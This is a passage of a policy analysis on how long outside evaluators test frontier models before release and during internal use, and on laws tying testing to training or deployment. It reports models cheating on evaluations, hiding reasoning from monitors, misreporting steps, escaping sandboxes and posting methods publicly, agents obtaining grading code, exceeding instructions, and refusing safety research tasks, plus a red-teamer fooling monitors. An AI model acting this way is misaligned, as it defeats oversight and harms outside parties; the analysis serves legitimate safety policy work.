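None of these twelve releases has a documented testing window of 20 business days, and for seven of them the longest stated window was eight days or less. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received it four weeks (20 business days) before release but describes its evaluation as taking three weeks.

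Evaluators used most of the longer windows to test capabilities. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5 or Opus 5.5. AISI and Apollo, which do test alignment, had some of the shortest windows in the table. Those short windows were all for Anthropic models released within about four months, so they may reflect one company's schedule in that period more than a general neglect of alignment.

The comparison with the Code is a little unfair to developers, because the 20 days include preparation, some of which an evaluator can do before it gets the model. But the stated windows can also overstate how long evaluators have for testing, because an evaluator who gets access a week before launch may have to finish writing up its results well before launch.

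The record also has large gaps. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not state how long it had. Chen warns that the models with published testing periods may not be typical.

### What evaluators lose when time is short

An evaluator with a few days has to leave out whole kinds of test. AISI used its three working days with Opus 4.6 to look for one behaviour, sabotage of AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which the model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. AISI found no sabotage, but acknowledged that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other routes to harm. A model might also sabotage research so rarely that a small set of tests would miss it.

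In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the model's limits quickly. The model did too well for the tasks to reveal them. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Extra days with the model would have solved only part of the problem, because METR also needed harder tasks, which it could have built before testing began if it had had enough staff.

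A rushed evaluator may also underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full abilities. On one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6's score more than doubled when it used an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) instead of the standard one. An outside tester with three days will probably use whatever scaffold it already has.

Interpreting the results takes time too. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.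 It didn't attribute this to a lack of time, but an evaluator needs time to read the transcripts, close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

The version tested matters as well as the number of days. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, but the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. METR (2026) tested a checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. It made its observations by 23 September and published them 47 days later.

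If the weights of the example model are final in mid-April and its limited release is on 1 May, evaluators can have about ten business days with the finished weights. To give them 20, the developer must either start the evaluation in early April with a version that is still changing or postpone the release to mid-May. A law that fixed only the number of days would encourage developers to hand over an earlier checkpoint, since that would not delay the release.

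Even a long testing period before release may not give evaluators the access they need. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had noticed the problems and shared them. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't check for this in a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

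### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the later checkpoint before launch. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, and good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments and a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published Apollo's statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

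AISI's results for the same model seem to conflict with this. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. However, when AISI showed each model two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%, where guessing would score 50%. So Opus 4.6 was better at spotting tests but mentioned them less often, at least in AISI's scenarios. Apollo's scenarios were probably more obviously tests, or prompted more comment for some other reason.

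AISI could report something useful after three days because it had tests ready and results from two earlier models for comparison. Apollo would have had to design new experiments. Short testing periods therefore suit evaluators who repeat old tests, which is a problem if models are learning to recognise those tests.

Twenty business days from 26 January would have ended on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. Even that may not have been enough time, because according to AISI, working out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 based on its other evidence, so Apollo's inconclusive result delayed the launch no more than a clean one would have. A rule that guaranteed evaluators 20 business days would not change that unless it also specified what happens when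 they can't reach a conclusion.

### When developers test alignment themselves

Developers can start testing much earlier than outsiders because they have every checkpoint. Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.6 throughout training to follow the capabilities most relevant to catastrophic risk. It tested multiple checkpoints with safety training, multiple "helpful-only" checkpoints without it, and the final release candidate. It based its capability assessment on the best score any checkpoint achieved.

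The published alignment results mostly describe the final version of Opus 4.6. They include an automated audit in which another model put it through about 2,400 simulated investigations. Anthropic began some alignment work earlier. During post-training, it monitored a sample of transcripts for internal signs of deception, distress or awareness of being tested, and collected reports from staff who used the model in an internal pilot.

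Anthropic ran capability evaluations repeatedly during training and its fullest alignment evaluation near the end, which is roughly what we would expect from the cost argument. It may also have run earlier audits that it didn't publish. Alignment results can change a lot during post-training, so Anthropic had a good reason to wait regardless of the law.

Anthropic was short of time even for its own tests. It used Opus 4.6 extensively to analyse the results and, "under time pressure", to debug the software that was evaluating the model. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own evaluation, but considered the risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. This reasoning is slightly circular, because that finding relied partly on the same evaluations.

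A fuller report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 came after the launch, as Anthropic had planned. The version that METR reviewed is dated 11 February, six days after release. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after release. METR had seen an unredacted version of the report and other private material, which made its review one of the most thorough outside reviews of the model's alignment risk.

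Assessments of later models relied partly on those of earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to the company's August risk report for the overall judgement. Relying on an earlier assessment saves work and can be reasonable when two models are very similar, but it becomes less convincing each time the same assessment is reused for a new model.

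The findings seem to have changed the products more than the launch dates. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission and had become better at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but neither finding affected its decision to release the model. With Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. It addressed these problems largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions its own chat service gives the model, and left fixes in training to future releases.

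That is an easy way to handle a fault found late. It protects users of the chat service immediately, but not necessarily customers who build their own products on the model. It also fits the earlier prediction that a developer close to launch will suppress a fault's symptoms and postpone fixing its cause.

A late finding can still improve the next model. AISI found that Opus 4.5 refused 60% of AI safety research tasks, while Opus 4.6 refused 26%. Anthropic had also built a test for the kind of refusal AISI had found in an earlier audit, and its newer model did better on that test too. AISI's findings probably influenced the improvement, though these results don't prove it.

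System cards are a poor source of evidence on delayed or cancelled releases, because companies write them for models they have decided to ship. A checkpoint that failed an alignment test during training, and was then trained further, might appear in a system card only as an anecdote.

### Short windows before any legal duty

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. Outside testers started on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. In September 2024, METR had six days to test o1-preview. The decline in testing time is smaller than these figures suggest, because the GPT-4 and GPT-4o projects involved many people testing successive versions, whereas METR was a single organisation running a particular set of tests.

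Press reports described similar pressure inside OpenAI. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that staff had rushed through new tests for catastrophic risk in about a week to meet the GPT-4o launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days as competition grew. But one tester, METR, had more time to test o3 that month than it had for GPT-4.5.

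These short testing windows came before the EU's duties began, so the duties can't have caused them, except perhaps by leading developers to prepare for the law. Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 73 days later. A testing period of twenty business days takes up 28 calendar days, or 38% of that interval, and the developer also has to train the model.

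Testing also finished shortly before launch whether or not the law applied. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its release. METR delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. AISI finished testing Opus 4.5 about four days before release. A legal trigger at release would produce this timing, but the o1-preview case shows that a launch date alone is enough to produce it.

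The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been the working deadline for testing. METR published its evaluation on 26 June 2026, the same day OpenAI gave the model to "trusted partners", according to R&D World. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, as Callahan notes in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. The 13 days between the two releases could have gone to further testing, but outsiders were already using the model.

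Some developers gave METR no time to test their models before release. METR lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that it ran without the companies' involvement.

### Before and after the legal dates

Three legal changes might have affected the testing windows. The EU's duties took effect in August 2025, SB 53 in January 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. The table gives the windows in business days, grouped by release date.

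| Period | METR | Other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | 5, 5, 5 and 11 to 15 | None in this sample |
| August to December 2025 | 15 and 10 | AISI: under 5, then 6; CAISI: 5 |
| January to July 2026 | Not stated | AISI: 3; CAISI: 5; SecureBio: 6 |
| From August 2026 | 10 and 10 | None in this sample |

METR offers the best comparison because it has testing windows from both before and after August 2025. If its work on o3 took three weeks, its average window rose from 7.5 business days in the earlier period to about 11 in the later one. But there are only eight windows, and if they were divided between the two periods at random, the later average would be at least this much higher about one time in five. Using OpenAI's shorter figure for o3 lowers that chance to about one in 18.

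The result also depends heavily on GPT-5. OpenAI released it five days after the EU duties began, but METR had started testing it on 10 July. Moving GPT-5 into the earlier group changes the averages to 9 and 10 business days, which removes almost all of the increase.

Changes in testing time within each company don't clearly show an effect of the law either. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to two or three weeks between February and April 2025, before the legal duties began, and fell to two weeks in November, after they took effect. Its time with Anthropic's models doubled from one week to two, but those figures are 19 months apart, and much else changed in between.

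SB 53 gives little reason to expect longer testing windows after January 2026, because it doesn't guarantee outside evaluators a minimum amount of time. AISI's shortest window came a month after the law took effect. The law's transparency reports could make more windows public, which would change the published average even if developers gave evaluators the same amount of time as before.

The ten-day windows of September 2026 came soon after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but also soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as Anthropic's first release since the company called for slower progress at the frontier. Anthropic had also broadened its own alignment evaluations to include longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Any of these changes could explain a somewhat longer window, and METR's unstated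 window for Mythos 5 in June may have been just as long.

In the same month, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, outside alignment evaluation may have shrunk just as METR's capability evaluations got more time. The Code doesn't require a company to choose AISI as its outside evaluator.

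On 22 September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. In November, Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

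METR's testing windows vary so much in length that researchers would need roughly ten comparable releases on each side of a legal date to have a good chance of detecting a real change of five business days. For the August 2026 date, they have only two later releases, both from one company. They can be more confident about how long the windows are than about whether the length is changing. The longest windows that METR had reported since August 2026 were 10 business days, half the 20 that the Code had suggested more than a year earlier.

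## Models put to use inside companies before release, or never released

A testing window is measured back from a model's release, so it doesn't show how long the company's staff had been using the model before then. Anthropic has published the dates needed to calculate that period for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. At that point it was offering the model, for cybersecurity use only, to a small group of organisations that maintain important software. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release, but it did so largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

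*Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays developing the model and using it internally. The essay said Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting". In June, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, which generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on METR's hardest software tasks. The US government used export controls to delay the public version, Fable 5.

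When a duty applies therefore depends on which kind of release the law refers to. California's transparency report for Mythos Preview was due around day 42 of internal use, but a duty tied to public release would not have applied during those four months.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The best figures on the gap between internal and public models come from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compares Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

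Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers also use. In a simple version, a model with capability C taking a benchmark of difficulty D has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers estimate all these values together from a large table of results. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

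According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so it leaves out any time when only a small team had access.

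Anthropic had earlier estimated that its models' scores on its index rose about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. At that pace, 5 points takes 4.4 months. But METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At the faster pace, 5 points takes only 2.3 months. Both conversions assume that Anthropic hasn't rescaled its index in the meantime.

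A fixed delay between internal use and public release also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the example model's developer starts using it internally in March, releases it in July, and keeps improving its internal models during those four months. By July, its best internal model would be about 4.5 points ahead of the example model at the old pace and about 8.6 points ahead at the new pace, even with the same legal trigger.

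METR's 95% confidence interval for the new pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate is 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR's time horizons also suggest a gap between public and internal models across several companies. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, while the best internal ones probably reached 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, the figures were about 1.5 hours for public models and three to four for internal ones. The internal models were probably ahead, but the uncertainty range for the public 50% figure alone was 5 to 61 hours, so the size of their lead can't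 be estimated precisely.

Outsiders who see only released models can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it seemed to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Staff had been using the model for six weeks by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

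### Models that staff consider too unsafe to release

The gap may have grown since September. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely.

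The article cites anonymous sources and gives no scores, so its claims can't be compared with the 5-point average. But outsiders have seen some of what the unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

The sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from human monitors or write a misleading version of it. If so, alignment evaluations that rely on reading a model's reasoning would be least reliable for these models, which most need to be evaluated.

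Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If the law required testing only before release, a company that withheld a model because it considered it dangerous would have no duty to test it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

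### What companies check before internal use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot of a model as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Snapshots could then use coding tools that let them act with little supervision. The 24-hour check in February 2026 was an extra step, added about a year after METR had called for tests at this stage.

The check found that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. Neither finding stopped internal use, and Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during that use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it also shut down similar evaluations belonging to other staff, despite warnings to be careful. In another, the model published internal technical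 material on a public website against the user's wishes.

Earlier versions also occasionally broke a rule and tried to hide it, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. A short check would probably miss behaviour this rare. If the true rate were one in 100,000, testers who examined 10,000 ordinary transcripts in a day would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. They would need about 300,000 transcripts to raise that chance to 95%. Tests that deliberately provoke the behaviour could find it much faster, but testers would first need to know what to look for.

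Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to staff. It believes the problem came mainly from greater capability, because the model's inclinations looked no worse than those of Opus 4.6. It describes the risk as ultimately manageable. It changed the training in response and found the final version greatly improved. Internal use therefore served partly as a test, though mistakes made during it affected real systems.

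The companies' safety frameworks set weaker requirements for internal use than for release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for regular Risk Reports on its public models. These reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, its latest Risk Report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. The public therefore had no risk assessment of Mythos Preview during the model's first six weeks of internal use.

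OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial increase in capability. For models that reach its highest risk level, it requires safeguards during development, not just before deployment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 added safety reviews for large-scale internal use of models that reach certain thresholds for automating AI research. Each company decides whether its own models are capable enough for these rules to apply.

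That decision can be hard to get right. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, almost four months later.

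Testing a model before internal use also does not guarantee that the safeguards around it are switched on. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

### Legal duties and voluntary checks

Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* argued that internal use could let a company accumulate a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing. It reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some explicitly defined it more broadly.

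That reading doesn't fit SB 53, which limits the word to third-party access and covers internal use separately. The table shows which checks on internal models are mandatory.

| Check on internal use | Is it compulsory? | Who learns the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A framework covering risks from internal use | Yes for large developers in California, and in New York from January 2027, but the company chooses the tests | The public can read the framework |
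| Regular summaries of risk assessments | Yes under the same two laws | A state office, in confidence |
| A full assessment before internal use in the EU | Disputed | The EU's AI Office, if the duty applies |
| Anthropic's 24-hour check | Only if Anthropic commits to it in its framework | The public, through the system card for Mythos Preview |
| An outside assessment by METR | No | The public, apart from redactions |

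### METR's assessments of internal models

METR has tried assessing companies on a schedule that doesn't depend on their releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, so it overlapped with the first three weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use.

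METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this second finding to offer considerably less reassurance in the following months.

The conclusion rests partly on how agents behaved on difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish a task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The agents were also much weaker at strategy and stealth than at engineering.

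METR also tested the companies' defences. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher planned in private notes that the monitors couldn't read. METR thinks the monitors would have caught an actual model almost immediately, because today's models have to work through hard problems in reasoning that monitors can read. Monitoring becomes much less reliable if models learn to hide that reasoning, as Mills's sources say some have.

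Much of this evidence could not have come from a test before release, because it concerned the company's monitoring and how staff used agents, as well as the models. METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than examining one model when it launches. But the report did not come out until 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended and six weeks after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card.

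The pilot also gave the companies considerable control. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact private information, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it thought the redaction mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement over some earlier arrangements.

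The next exercise, from August to October 2026, went deeper but covered only Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for more than 11 weeks. They did about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

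METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that is roughly right, internal use is now one of the main ways a frontier model affects the world, and this effect begins before release.

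METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially to anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement. A legal duty to allow such assessments would have the same problem unless a regulator could see the unredacted version.

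### Break-ins during tests

The most serious known incidents involving unreleased models happened while companies were testing them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI agents. OpenAI says a model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

METR's brief independent investigation, reported in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The attackers seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also said, in an account quoted in the newsletter *AI #195*, that five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. The incident therefore harmed an outside company and undermined the test.

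Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

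A test of Mythos Preview had already produced a smaller warning sign. A simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact a researcher. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic says the model didn't reach its own weights or any internal systems.

These cases complicate any law that would move testing earlier. Developers often give a model powerful tools and remove its restrictions to measure the most harm it could do. If the test environment does not fully contain the model, an early deadline produces evidence sooner but also creates the danger sooner.

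In the earlier calculation, testing the example model in February cost $3 million and brought the company and the public combined benefits of $7 million. Suppose that proper isolation and live monitoring add $1 million to the cost, and that the tests still carry a 0.0002 chance of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is then $1 million, so the net benefit falls from $4 million to $2 million. The tests remain worthwhile unless the chance of that harm rises above 0.0006. All these figures are invented. Most alignment evaluations are probably far less dangerous than tests of hacking ability.

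A trigger at internal use might not have prevented these incidents either, because they happened during tests. Like the rule on first flights, the law would have to cover dangerous tests as well as ordinary work.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. Neither model release nor internal use was the immediate problem, which suggests that companies can treat training itself as a point at which to check safety.

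### Whether release-based law caused companies to skip tests

There is no publicly known case of a company dropping a planned test of an internal model because the law required testing only at release. Anthropic generally let staff use each snapshot of its earlier models after only the routine evaluations. Commercial pressure and confidence in those evaluations explain this practice at least as well as the law does.

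Companies have also tested internal models when no release required it. Four of them gave METR their best internal models in early 2026. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour check less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the law's provisions on internal use might have encouraged it. However, Anthropic attributed the check to the model's jump in capability. The company also assessed Mythos Preview's alignment to the standard it uses for a full public release, although the limited release already reduced many of the risks.

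However, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview more thoroughly for its release than for internal use, a difference the law allowed but didn't cause. The model had one day of dedicated alignment checks before most staff could use it, while the assessment Anthropic published six weeks later took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Some of the later evidence came from internal use, so Anthropic couldn't have completed the same assessment in February.

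This judgement relies heavily on one company's published account of itself, and a company that skips a test has little reason to announce it. In its January 2025 argument for earlier testing, METR called for much stronger whistleblower protection, because outsiders otherwise have little assurance that companies follow their own policies.

A longer compulsory check might have caught some of Mythos Preview's problems, but probably not all of them. If the law had required ten working days of testing from 23 February, staff would have started using the model on about 9 March, two weeks later than they did. Testers would have had time to run the long work sessions that Anthropic says its one-day check neglected, and could well have seen the model taking reckless shortcuts. They would have been much less likely to catch its rare attempts at concealment.

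## Proposals to tie testing to training, internal use or the calendar

Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for models that companies release commercially. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for assessments before that stage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and ways to slow the frontier as a whole. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

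The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, had taken a similar position in October. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) says safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Anyone can see a public release, but a regulator needs some way to learn that training or internal use has begun. Companies also have some freedom to decide what counts as either.

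### Rules that begin with training

The United States briefly had a legal trigger tied to training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to describe how they protected the run and the model weights, and to hand over the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, which gave the government a way to notice a company that had the hardware for a huge run but hadn't reported one.

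In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would include training runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Such reporting takes little extra work, because a company has to plan a large run in detail anyway. But it doesn't delay the run, and a report on a planned run can't include test results, because the model doesn't exist yet. A developer could also avoid reporting by staying under a compute threshold, for example by building on an existing model.

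California's SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, would have gone much further. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely.

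The bill also required developers to complete an assessment before first using a model for anything other than training or evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It could not use the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. For the example model, the security measures would have been due before training began in the autumn, and the tests by 1 March. SB 53 sets no deadline for tests before internal use.

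SB 1047 would also have required a developer to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using a model, so California would have known about the example model's internal use by 31 March. The weak point was the exception for evaluation. An engineer who uses a new model to fix real software and then fills in a feedback form is arguably both working and evaluating the model, and a company could have continued such a "pilot" for a long time.

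Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is an objection to the bill's threshold, and it would apply equally to a law that used the same threshold but required tests at release.

Amodei's assessment at the start of training has the same limit as the 2023 order, because there is no new model to test yet. It could still cover tests of the previous model, forecasts for the new one, the security of the computers that will hold the weights, and the isolation of any environment where the model will practise using tools. The last two have become much more important since models broke out of test environments in 2026.

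Anthropic has tried something similar on itself by delaying pretraining of its next models, planned for November, by at least six weeks, until January, so that it can improve alignment and protect the weights better. Constantin reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's staff have also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

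Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay of only two to three days because the company's other research continues during the pause, though this may be a slight underestimate. They could both be right, since a company can lose ground to a competitor without much changing the date of dangerous capabilities. If the purpose is to have the weights well protected on the day they first exist, the pause is worthwhile, because it gives the security team six extra weeks and sets progress back by only about three days.

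### A wait before the model helps build its successor

The speed limit in Amodei's essay is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

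Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. This is shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Amodei says the 14-day period may grow.

Investors did not seem worried by the announcement. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. But one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence about the cost of waiting.

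The waiting period restricts one use of a model and doesn't require any tests. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Staff could use the example model for customer support, product work or safety research from the first day. If the developer planned its alignment evaluations for June, it could comply without moving them earlier. In Amodei's outline, the duty to test comes from the separate rule on risk assessments.

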